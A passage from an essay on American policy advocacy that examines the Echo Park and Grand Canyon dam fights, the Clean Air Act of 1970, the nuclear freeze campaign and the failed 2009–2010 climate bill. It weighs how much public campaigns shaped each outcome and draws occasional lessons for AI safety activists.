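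Senators have some reason to fear these campaigns. Alan Dixon of Illinois lost his 1992 primary to Carol Moseley Braun, who had campaigned mainly against his vote to confirm Clarence Thomas. In 2004 Pat Toomey challenged Specter in a Republican primary and brought up Specter's vote against Bork seventeen years earlier. In the Niskanen Center's 2020 podcast *How Court Nominations Polarize Interest Groups and Voters*, the political scientist Alex Badas described similar evidence from surveys. Voters who disagreed with their senator's votes on Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh were less likely to support that senator at the next election, especially if they knew a lot about politics.

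Most nominees still win confirmation. Kastellec suggested on the same podcast that groups keep paying for public campaigns partly because advertisements show donors that the groups are fighting, which helps an organisation even when it loses.

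## Earth Day and the Clean Air Act of 1970

Like Bork's opponents, the conservation groups that first learned to flood Congress with mail were trying to stop something, in their case federal dams in the canyons of the West in the 1950s and 1960s. Supporters of clean air had a harder task at the end of the 1960s because they wanted Congress to pass a costly new law over the objections of the country's largest industry, car making. They got a stricter law than the president or either chamber had proposed at the start of 1970. Scholars still disagree about how much credit belongs to the environmental movement and how much to politicians competing for voters who already cared about pollution.

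### Echo Park and the Grand Canyon

The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams in the West, planned two dams inside Dinosaur National Monument, a remote set of canyons on the Colorado-Utah border. One would have flooded a valley called Echo Park. In the summer of 1950 the historian Bernard DeVoto attacked the plan in the *Saturday Evening Post*, which had millions of readers, most of whom had never heard of the monument. He listed cancelled plans that would have flooded parts of the Glacier, Mammoth Cave and Grand Canyon national parks, and warned that some had been revived repeatedly. Axios' *When conservationists chose Dinosaur National Monument over Glen Canyon* (2025) credits DeVoto with turning two obscure dams into a national issue, and quotes the historian Glenn Sandiford on the letters that "poured into Washington" that summer. Conservation magazines made the same case,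 but mostly to people who already agreed.

Nine organisations, including the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, formed a coalition against the dams. The encyclopedia entry *Echo Park Dam Controversy* describes some of their methods. David Brower, the Sierra Club's executive director, made two films about the monument, and Howard Zahniser of the Wilderness Society often showed one of them in the halls of Congress. The club also ran boat trips down the river in 1953 and 1954 to disprove the claim that the rapids were too dangerous for visitors. In 1954, according to EBSCO's history of the dispute, subcommittees in both chambers approved the Colorado River project that included the dams, but Congress did not pass it that year.

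Representative John Saylor of Pennsylvania estimated that for every letter complaining about the project's cost, five hundred asked Congress to save Dinosaur. The figure appears in *January on Capitol Hill*, a chapter of the history *War for the Colorado River*. Saylor may have overestimated, since he was one of the Echo Park dam's main opponents in the House, but legislators could have learned something useful from even a much lower ratio. Most of the writers objected to one part of the project and had no strong view on the rest, so its sponsors could satisfy them by giving up only that part. In 1956 Congress approved the project without the Echo Park dam. In return, the conservation groups stopped opposing the other dams, including a huge one at Glen Canyon, a concession Brower later regretted.

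The sponsors also had reason to settle because they could not easily fight two opponents at once. Californian interests, which wanted the river's water for themselves, were running a separate publicity campaign against the whole project.

Ten years later the bureau wanted two dams in the Grand Canyon, to generate electricity and help pay for a canal to Arizona. In June 1966 the Sierra Club bought full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. According to Capital Research Center's *IRS Revokes Sierra Club's (c)(3) Status in 1966*, the advertisements carried coupons that readers could mail to the president, the interior secretary, the chairman of the House Interior Committee or their own members of Congress. That summer the Sierra Club Bulletin (1966) reported that the club had also endorsed a bill by Saylor to enlarge the national park. When supporters of the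 dams said that a reservoir would give visitors a closer view of the canyon, the club asked in its next advertisement whether to flood the Sistine Chapel as well, so that tourists could get nearer the ceiling.

The campaign also put the club's tax status at risk, because the law limits lobbying by charities. The day after the first advertisement appeared, a federal marshal delivered a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warning the club that donors might no longer be able to deduct their gifts. The IRS ruled against the club in December. High Country News' *The uncompromising environmentalist behind the Sierra Club* attributes the ruling to the unprecedented wave of letters to Congress, but the IRS sent its warning before much of that mail could have arrived. Large gifts fell immediately, while membership rose sharply, according to *In Appreciation*, the Sierra Club's obituary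 of Jerry Mander, who wrote the advertisements. According to Big Think, newspapers presented the case as an attack by powerful bureaucrats on a small, idealistic organisation, and the coverage told many more people about the dams.

Congress approved the canal without the dams in 1968. Conservationists were again not the only opponents of the dams. Politicians in the Pacific Northwest feared that money from the dams would pay for diverting water from the Columbia River, and one of them, Henry Jackson, chaired the Senate Interior Committee. A coal-fired power station supplied the electricity instead, which caused some air pollution.

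### Pollution rises in the polls

The first federal air pollution law, passed in 1955, paid for research and offered help to states that wanted it. Laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967 each gave the federal government a little more power but left most air standards to the states. States were often reluctant to be strict because they were competing for factories. In *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (2020), Daniels, Follett and Davis recount that William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), remembered Alabama's governor advertising in Indiana newspapers for companies that wanted to pollute more freely.

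Most people first encountered air pollution where they lived. Los Angeles residents formed Stamp Out Smog in the late 1950s, and Pittsburgh residents founded the Group Against Smog and Pollution in 1969. Local disputes like these often cut across party lines, whereas the environment later became one of the most partisan issues in American politics. Partly for this reason, AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* suggests that AI safety campaigners should look for local issues.

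Other events made pollution a national concern. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that pesticides could harm people as well as birds, and in early 1969 a blowout at an offshore well covered beaches near Santa Barbara, California, in oil. Gallup asked Americans to choose from a list the three problems that most needed the government's attention. The share who chose air and water pollution rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. Membership of seven national conservation groups grew from 124,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969, according to figures cited in Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998).

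The White House commissioned its own polling. In a May 1971 survey, 79 per cent of people called air and water pollution a very important problem, and 77 per cent wanted to close any factory that continually broke pollution laws. Support for closures fell to 45 per cent when the question mentioned that many of their neighbours would lose their jobs, but that was still more than the share who disagreed. Daniels and colleagues use the survey to show how popular the cause was, but it took place several months after the Clean Air Act became law, so it cannot show what legislators knew when they were writing the bill. Publicity about the law may also have caused some of the support.

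### Nixon, Muskie and Earth Day

Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, ended up working on air pollution because Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, had put him on the unglamorous Public Works Committee as punishment for his independence. "What the hell do I care about air coming from Maine?" Muskie reportedly asked. In 1963 he became the first chairman of the committee's pollution subcommittee, where he worked on all the air pollution laws that followed. By 1970 he was the Democrat most likely to run against President Nixon in 1972.

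Distillations notes that Nixon barely mentioned the environment in his 1968 campaign. On the first day of 1970 he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects. Later that month he promised Congress the most comprehensive and costly pollution programme in American history. Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) attributes the promise to his rivalry with Muskie. On 10 February he followed it with 37 proposals, including national air quality standards. But his aide John Whitaker remembered Nixon telling him in private not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because it was impossible, and not to hurt the economy.

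Nixon did all this before Earth Day, so the event itself cannot explain his programme. But politicians had known it was coming since the previous autumn, when Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, announced it. Nelson recruited a Republican representative, Pete McCloskey, as co-chairman. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million people, nearly one American in ten, took part in rallies, teach-ins and clean-ups. The turnout was good evidence that many voters did care about pollution, as they had told pollsters.

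In May a task force sponsored by Ralph Nader published a 548-page report on air pollution by John Esposito. Esposito mocked Nixon for jumping on the environmental bandwagon, "the cheapest ride in town", and blamed Muskie for the weakness of the 1967 law. Representative Ken Hechler of West Virginia, who usually supported Nader, called the attack on Muskie unfair and said Esposito had ignored eighteen telephone calls pleading with him to give his information to the congressional committees working on the new bill. Hathaway (1970), in *Representative Hechler Hits Unjustified Criticism of Dedicated Legislator*, placed the complaint in the official record of Congress.

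The task force was therefore threatening Muskie's reputation as the Senate's "Mr. Clean" just as he was preparing to run for president, rather than giving him the research help that lobbyists usually give their allies. The bill he introduced in December 1969 directed regulators to consider whether pollution controls were technically feasible, but the bill his subcommittee wrote the following summer did not. The timing fits a response to Nader. But Muskie told the Senate that he had learned from the failures of earlier laws, and Ruckelshaus remembered him being furious with car makers, who he thought had lied to him about their voluntary efforts. The report may have pushed him further in a direction he was already taking.

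### What the Act required

The Act required the EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants. The limits had to protect health, including that of vulnerable people such as the old, the young and the sick, whatever the cost to industry. Each state then had nine months to write a plan for meeting them, which could restrict traffic and where factories were built. If a state failed to produce an adequate plan, the EPA had to write one itself.

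Car makers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90 per cent from 1970 levels in their 1975 models, and make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. They could get one extra year if they showed they could not meet the deadline. Citizens could sue polluters who broke the rules, and the EPA if it failed to do something the law required. Muskie's staff made the power to sue the EPA more useful by replacing "may" with "shall" in much of the text, which left officials fewer excuses for delay.

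Several of these provisions grew much stronger during 1970, for different reasons. The Nixon administration proposed the national standards. Two years earlier, Muskie had warned against a "straitjacket of Federal standards" because he feared Congress would set them low enough to suit the most reluctant states. He changed his mind after Nixon's proposal, partly because a health-based standard made little sense if it protected people in one region better than people in another.

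The administration had wanted the 90 percent cut in car pollution by 1980. Senator Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, did the most to move the deadline up to 1975. According to Leon Billings, the subcommittee's staff director, Eagleton complained that Congress kept promising the public action and then did nothing because it set no deadlines. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, was confident that industry could invent the technology it needed. The car companies said they could not, but during one meeting a General Motors engineer followed a Senate lawyer, Tom Jorling, into the restroom and said they could build a clean car if Congress told them to.

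Joseph Sax, a law professor in Michigan, supplied the idea of citizen lawsuits. He took it to Senator Philip Hart, who asked Muskie, his closest friend in the Senate, to consider it. Billings said that Muskie hated the idea, but that Baker and Eagleton liked it because they had been wondering what anyone could do if the government ignored its own deadlines. Sax had a worked-out proposal, a friendly senator and good timing, but no large organisation behind him.

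Billings later said that the senators had written the bill in a closed room "without the influence of lobbyists". He had an obvious interest in crediting the senators and their staff, and Sax's success shows that outsiders could have some influence. But Daniels and colleagues find little sign that environmental groups shaped the text, and outside lobbying by the car industry was no more effective. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970) describes telegrams from Kentucky car dealers to John Sherman Cooper, the committee's senior Republican. Cooper conceded that the companies would have to spend heavily and that cars might cost more, but he still supported the deadline. Car dealers, like the bankers who fought tax withholding in 1983, were well-known local businesspeople, but the bankers also mobilised millions of customers, which the dealers apparently did not do.

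### The November election and the final bill

The House passed its bill in June by 374 votes to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine's *Climate Action Needs Bipartisan Spirit*. The bill largely followed the administration's proposals, and members had narrowly rejected an amendment to add the 1975 deadline. The Senate passed its much stricter version by 73 to 0 on 22 September. Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a single text.

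Five days before the Senate vote, Whitaker advised the White House not to oppose the Senate bill openly, because doing so would look "too soft on pollution" and would probably fail anyway. Instead, officials encouraged House negotiators to resist, and some hoped to delay the bill until the next year.

Just before the midterm elections of 3 November, the House negotiators accepted the 1975 deadline. After the elections, according to Billings, none of them could quite remember agreeing to it, and the argument resumed. If he was right, this is unusually direct evidence that elections affected the bill, since the negotiators and their arguments hadn't changed. But Billings was not a neutral source, because he was Muskie's ally in the negotiations. The White House was also pressing the House negotiators to hold firm, so the elections may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

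In December the House negotiators offered to accept the deadline if car makers could get unlimited extensions. Several senators were ready to compromise on one additional year. Muskie refused, saying that the public expected the deadline and that there should be no bill without it. The other Senate negotiators backed him, and the House side gave way.

Nixon considered a veto because of the rules on cars, but aides persuaded him to sign the bill and seek amendments later, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020). He signed it on 31 December and did not invite Muskie to the ceremony. Four months later he told car executives in his office that his views were "extremely pro-business". The EPA and Congress later postponed the car deadlines several times, but manufacturers put catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, in most new American cars from the 1975 model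 year.

### The Dirty Dozen

Some of the Earth Day organisers moved on to elections. Their group, Environmental Action, published a "Dirty Dozen" list of House members with poor environmental records and campaigned to defeat them in 1970. Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again?* (2019) quotes Denis Hayes, Earth Day's national coordinator, explaining that each target had to have a bad record, be in a tight race, and represent a district with an environmental problem that voters cared about.

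Seven of the twelve lost. The first was George Fallon of Baltimore, who chaired the House Public Works Committee and opposed mass transit. Paul Sarbanes beat him in the Democratic primary. Hayes said other politicians concluded that if Fallon was vulnerable, everyone was. HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017) credits hundreds of student canvassers, many of them too young to vote, with defeating all seven.

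The twelve lost at an unusually high rate, since about 95 per cent of House members who sought re-election that year won, but the organisers had deliberately picked members who were already in danger. Ten of the twelve were Republicans, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Fallon was 68 and had been in the House since 1945, which would have helped a younger challenger whatever the issue. Measuring the campaign's effect would require comparing the twelve with equally vulnerable members who were not on the list, and the organisers' accounts don't include that comparison. The accounts show that the group chose its targets well. It may also have tipped some close races, but the number of defeats doesn't show how many.

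Later lists had mixed results. Grunge's *What Did The Dirty Dozen Mean In 1970?* reports that four of the twelve targets lost in 1972 and eight in 1974, when the Watergate scandal cost many Republicans their seats. The national mood probably explains much of that difference.

The campaign also came too late to explain most of the Clean Air Act. Both chambers had passed their versions before the November election, and if Billings remembered correctly, House negotiators became less willing to accept the car deadline after the election. McCloskey, interviewed in KQED's *Co-Sponsor of First Earth Day Hopes to Repeat Its Political Impact*, nevertheless listed the Act among the laws that followed the seven defeats. The defeats more likely affected later votes, such as those on the Clean Water Act of 1972. Even if the group caused only one or two of the defeats, other members could have believed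 it caused all seven and voted more cautiously.

### Did the movement cause the law?

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why clean air laws should be hard to pass. Everyone gains a little from cleaner air, whether or not they worked for it, so most people have reason to leave the work to others. A few car companies, each with a lot to lose, can organise far more easily. Many readers of Olson concluded that industry should have won.

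The legal scholar Daniel Farber argued that 1970 was an exception, which he called a "republican moment": a period when large numbers of people join movements and argue about the common good, so that ordinary bargaining between interests matters less. The term does not refer to the Republican Party. Lazarus (2003), in *A Different Kind of "Republican Moment" in Environmental Law*, credits Farber with first suggesting this explanation for modern environmental laws. Earth Day is the best evidence for this explanation.

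Schroeder replies that self-interest could have produced the same laws. He uses a standard equation for whether a person will bother to vote:

R = pb − c + d

R is the reward from voting, b is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, and p is the chance that one vote decides the election. The trouble of going to the polls is c, and d is any satisfaction from the act itself. If cleaner air is worth $1,000 to someone and the chance of deciding the election is one in ten million, then pb is a hundredth of a cent, far less than c. This is another form of Olson's problem, because the benefit is large but one person's contribution hardly matters.

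The problem does not arise for people who were going to vote anyway. They are already making the effort to vote, so a promise of cleaner air can affect which candidate they choose even if they never join a group. Politicians therefore have a reason to make the promise even if no one has organised these voters. Schroeder supposes, as an illustration, that about four times as many people would vote on the environment as belonged to environmental groups. That would make a bloc of four to five million, or 5 to 7 per cent of the votes cast for president in 1968. Nixon had won that election by less than one percentage point, so even a much smaller bloc would have been worth trying to win.

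This is the credit-claiming explanation, in which politicians compete to be seen as responsible for something popular. In the best-known version, published in 1985, E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that Muskie and Nixon would each have preferred a milder law, but neither could let the other look greener, so they kept proposing stricter terms until the law was stricter than either wanted. They also argued that the law was stricter because environmental groups were too weak to have much influence. A well-established group could have accepted a compromise and vouched for it to the public. Without one, Muskie had no protection against the charge that he had sold out, which is roughly what Nader's task force had accused him of.

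Muskie's change of mind on national standards fits this account well, as does the White House's fear of opposing the bill in public, especially given what Nixon later told the car executives. But Nixon stopped bidding after February and mostly tried to limit the bill. Eagleton and Baker, who were not competing with him for the presidency, added some of its strictest provisions.

The difference between the House and Senate bills also suggests that public opinion did not settle the details. The House passed its bill only weeks after Earth Day, and the Senate passed a far stricter one three months later. Voters had not changed their minds that much over the summer, and almost every member of each chamber voted for its bill. Public concern made it very risky to vote against a clean air bill, so a handful of senators and their staff could decide how strict the law would be.

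Congress would probably have passed some clean air law in 1970 without Earth Day, because the existing one was about to expire. Cronon, in *Regulatory Rescue*, points out that many of the period's environmental laws came before the surge of public concern in 1969 and 1970. Ahlers argues that the 1970 Act continued a gradual expansion of federal power that had begun in 1955. These are good reasons to doubt that one day of demonstrations created environmental law, but they explain less well why Congress suddenly stopped deferring to the states and to industry's view of what was feasible.

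Johnston's *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (2014) gives more weight to competition between states. Older industrial states were already moving towards stricter rules, and national minimum standards stopped less developed states from undercutting them. That could explain why some legislators wanted national standards, but it does not easily explain votes of 374 to 1 and 73 to 0, since many of those legislators represented states that would lose the advantage of looser rules.

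The movement most plausibly contributed by making pollution matter more to voters, which gave Nixon and Muskie an issue to compete over. It was not solely responsible for voters' concern, since the smog and the oil spill were alarming in themselves. Rising incomes may also have increased that concern. Schroeder notes that median family income grew by more than a third in the 1960s, after inflation, and that richer people tend to want more environmental protection.

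The car makers were also unusually weak opponents. In September 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls, so senators had little reason to trust them about what controls were possible. *Global Warming and the Problem of Policy Innovation* (Schroeder 2009) lists industry's weakness, public urgency, media attention and workable proposals among the conditions that made the early environmental laws possible. Schroeder writes that those conditions did not last and that new environmental lawmaking had slowed greatly by about 1976.

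## The nuclear freeze and the 2009–2010 climate bill

In 1970 supporters of clean air had a worried public and a few senators who were ready to write a strict law. The campaign for a nuclear freeze, which began in 1980 and dwindled later in the decade, had the support of about seven in ten Americans but never got the agreement it asked for. The climate bill of 2009 was detailed and had plenty of money and some of the country's largest companies behind it, but few organised voters were pressing for it when it ran into trouble in the Senate.

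### A question for town meetings

In the late 1970s, American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of these groups that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. In April 1980, she and three peace organisations published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and on the missiles and aircraft that carried them.

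Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes the four-year plan that Forsberg and a colleague drew up. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large mainstream organisations, then the wider public, before taking the issue into elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts dismayed the national leaders by putting the freeze on the ballot early, in November 1980, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. One local organiser, interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, called the ballot question "a marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave volunteers a reason to hold house meetings and rallies and to buy television spots.

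Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits much of the campaign's success to its simple demand. Most arms control proposals were too technical for ordinary voters, but anyone could say yes or no to a freeze, and supporters could present it in the same words to a church, a union or a city council. Opponents thought the demand was too simple. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer" to a real problem. President Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would preserve its lead, while the campaign maintained that the two sides were roughly equal.

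In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, together covering about a third of the American electorate, voted on the freeze. It won in nine of the ten states and lost in three of the other places. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed, almost the same as the year before.

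The campaign was only partly responsible for these numbers. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, points out that Reagan was raising military spending and cutting social programmes during a deep recession, with unemployment at 10.8 per cent by the end of 1982. Reagan had also talked publicly about a limited nuclear war in Europe. Some people probably voted for the freeze because they were frightened of him or angry about the economy. But the campaign had given them a proposal to vote for, and by mid-1982 it was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

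### What Congress did with the freeze

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The White House saw the freeze as a serious threat, and Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told a group of officials he ran from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department to travel the country speaking against it. According to Peterson, the White House also hoped to use abortion and school prayer to separate religious supporters of the freeze from the secular activists who ran the campaign. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement.

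In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a resolution backing Reagan's approach to arms talks instead of one supporting a nuclear freeze. Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution.

The House resolution was non-binding, so the president did not have to negotiate a freeze. Later the same month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. A member could please supporters of the freeze with one vote and supporters of the arms build-up with the other. The campaign's short, general demand made this easier because it didn't commit anyone to oppose a particular weapon.

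In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the freeze might become a "nuclear right to life movement", whose supporters would vote against any legislator who opposed it. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan, who had fought it, won 49 states and 59 per cent of the vote. If 72 per cent of voters supported the freeze, as in the 1983 polls, then at least 31 per cent of voters (72 + 59 − 100) both supported it and voted for Reagan. Like background checks for gun buyers in 2013, the freeze was very popular, but few people chose a candidate because of it.

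### Did the freeze change Reagan?

Wittner argues that the campaign succeeded anyway, because it pushed Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters, "I'm with you." In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that all nuclear weapons be abolished. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the two countries negotiated large cuts. Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and said that he had absorbed some of their demands into his own thinking.

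Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. In 1945, long before the freeze movement, Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and he believed that an arms build-up would eventually persuade the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts. The White House treated the freeze as a threat to his electoral coalition. His advisers discussed presenting him as a peacemaker, but they did not consider adopting a freeze, and the build-up continued. The movement had also lost most of its strength before his second term, when the important negotiations took place.

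Reagan's remark to Shultz is the best evidence for Wittner, because Reagan made it in private and linked the idea to political pressure. It is less convincing as evidence that the pressure changed his mind, since he already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons some day and may have just acted on that belief sooner. The change in his public language is easier to credit to the campaign, because it came so soon after the resolution and his staff were worried about that problem.

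Protest could also affect policy in ways that officials didn't intend. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own, an offer known as the zero option. On History News Network, Wittner writes that Richard Burt of the State Department told a European activist that officials had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. The officials wanted to weaken the protests, but in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty based on the offer. This is better evidence for the influence of the European movement than of the American freeze, which was still small in 1981.

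Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, put numbers on the dispute while looking for historical precedents for protests against AI. Harrison estimated that protests made Reagan's shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. The measure is

influence = P(event with protests) − P(event without protests)

If Reagan had a 70 per cent chance of changing course with the protests and a 40 per cent chance without them, for example, the protests' influence would be 30 percentage points. Harrison had at first subtracted the probability without protests from 100 per cent, because the event did happen, which would give 60 points in this example. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that an event can happen without having been certain, so this method overstated the effect of protest. Harrison agreed and edited the piece.

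The ranges are Harrison's personal judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, warned that important factors might be missing, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Harrison also describes the first outcome vaguely, as a move towards a "nuclear freeze", which Reagan never accepted. Because Harrison was looking for cases in which protest might have worked, the list cannot show how often it does. The estimates still help separate two claims that Wittner combines, that the protests changed Reagan's language and that they led to the treaties. A president can change his language on his own, but a treaty also needs a willing partner, so the protests should get less credit for the treaties.

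### The bargain behind the climate bill

Cap and trade limits pollution through a market. The government sets a limit on total emissions and gives or sells companies permits that add up to that limit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. In 1990 Congress used this method against acid rain, with the support of the first President Bush and of Fred Krupp, who ran the Environmental Defense Fund. Emissions fell more, and at a lower cost, than expected.

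Krupp and others hoped to do the same for greenhouse gases. In January 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several other environmental organisations joined the heads of more than two dozen large companies in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). The members planned to agree on a bill and then lobby for it together. They expected business support to bring Republican votes, which they needed because some Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for a cap. USCAP published its plan in January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president.

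*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) argues that the bargain favoured the companies. A company could help write the bill in USCAP while belonging to a trade association that was lobbying against it. The environmental groups had no such fallback. They needed a law more than the companies did, and their agreement barred them from campaigning for a stricter one. They kept making concessions, particularly on free permits and on offsets, which let a company pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions.

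In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. If those eight Republicans had voted with their party, the bill would have failed, 211 to 220.

That August, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, shouted down Democrats at town hall meetings over both the climate bill and Obama's health bill. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats one vote short of the sixty they needed to end a filibuster. Senators tried several weaker versions of the climate bill, but Republicans who had once supported a cap on emissions backed away. Among them was John McCain, who had sponsored two earlier climate bills and was facing a primary challenge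 from a conservative radio host. In July the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote. House Democrats had taken a political risk to pass their version, and they lost their majority that November.

### Skocpol's comparison with health reform

Skocpol asked why the health bill became law in March 2010 while the climate bill died. Both were long, complicated and unpopular with the Tea Party, and they went through the same Congress during the same recession. She found an important difference in what each bill's supporters had built beforehand.

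Health reformers had set up Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations with a plan for all fifty states. The coalition cost $47 million over two years. Its national member groups agreed on common principles and contributed staff and money, and local partners lobbied in the districts of nearly all the Democrats in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform. After Brown's victory, many Democrats wanted to drop the health bill. HCAN gave up its favourite provision, a government-run insurance plan, and kept local groups pressing legislators to pass the rest of the bill.

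Supporters of the climate bill spent far more, but mostly on expert staff, negotiation and advertising. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year. Another campaign, Clean Energy Works, sent about 200 organisers to 28 states, but it started only after the House vote. Its slogan was "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", with no explanation of how the bill would help a particular family. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it could cost a household up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of people said they understood the term "cap and trade".

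Skocpol thought the advertisers treated the public as background support and left the details to insiders. When the insiders failed, nobody outside Washington was ready to insist on a compromise. The environmentalist Bill McKibben largely agreed, writing in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that the Washington groups might have done better with a real grassroots movement to turn to, but that such a movement hardly existed.

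The comparison is suggestive, but the two bills needed different votes. HCAN had to keep Democrats from deserting a Democratic bill. A similar climate network might have kept some Democrats on board, but it would also have had to win over Republicans or coal-state Democrats. Skocpol also reports that the Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed about health reform dismissed HCAN's efforts. They may have underrated pressure they didn't see, as senators did during the Bork fight, but their testimony doesn't support her account.

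### The recession, the filibuster and organised opposition

Eric Pooley, a journalist whose book on the bill was one of Skocpol's main sources, had joined the Environmental Defense Fund by the time she published. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he replied that USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House, and that its members had never expected the coalition to win the Senate alone. He said they had tried to recruit unions, veterans and religious groups, with limited success, and could not spend years building a movement first because the 2008 election had given them only a brief opportunity. Pooley had an interest in defending his employer's strategy, but he was right that waiting would have hurt the bill's chances, since the Democrats lost the House in 2010.

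Pooley also blamed the recession, Obama's decision to put health care first, and the oil industry, which he said had largely stayed out of the House fight and then campaigned hard in the summer of 2009. Skocpol replied that the health bill passed in the same economy. Time gave a good reason why the two bills might differ, which was that health insurance at least addressed people's fear of losing their jobs, while a cap on emissions would have raised their energy costs. The magazine also quoted George Voinovich, a former Republican senator, on his party's attitude: "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it."

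Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, thought the worst mistake was not using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some bills with a simple majority. Democrats used it to finish health reform. In Grist, Romm cited Pooley's account of a March 2009 meeting where Reid said he might use it for the climate bill. Krupp and Jim Rogers, the head of the power company Duke Energy, argued against it. Rogers wanted the sixty-vote rule because it protected the concessions his company had won.

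Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that there were not enough votes. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats voted for a Republican measure that ruled out reconciliation for climate legislation. This shows that the filibuster was partly a choice, though it does not prove Romm wrong, because some of those Democrats might still have supported a climate bill that needed only a simple majority. Democrats from industrial states preferred a rule that spared them a difficult vote, and Skocpol thought that only pressure from their own constituents would change that.

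Later events gave each side some support. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, through reconciliation and without any Republican votes. It subsidised clean energy instead of capping emissions, so it offered companies and households visible benefits, as Skocpol had advised. According to Washington Monthly, businesses did not unite against the bill, so its opponents never paid for a large advertising campaign.

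### How environmentalism became partisan

USCAP's strategy depended on Republicans who would support a moderate environmental bill, and by 2009 hardly any were left in Congress. Skocpol measured the change with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 13.5 points in 1980 to 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010.

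Republican voters did not demand most of this shift. From the mid-1990s to 2006, the two parties' voters differed by only 10 to 15 points on whether the government spent too little on the environment. Skocpol attributes the change in Congress to industry lobbying, conservative donors and think tanks that cast doubt on climate science. She cites a study that found that 130 of 141 books disputing environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, had links to such think tanks.

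Voters followed later. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in 2007. Concern then fell, most sharply among Republicans. Skocpol cites work by the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, who tracked public concern every three months from 2002. They found that concern rose when Democratic politicians warned about the climate and fell when Republicans in Congress opposed environmental bills. Extreme weather and news about science had no significant effect. This complicates campaigns based on constituent opinion, because legislators were helping to create the opinion they were supposed to follow.

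In the AI Impacts essay that recommended local issues to AI safety campaigners, Jeffrey Heninger argues that this division was avoidable. Environmentalism was bipartisan in the United States in the 1980s, and it still is in some European and East Asian democracies. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he focuses on environmentalists because other activists can learn from their choices.

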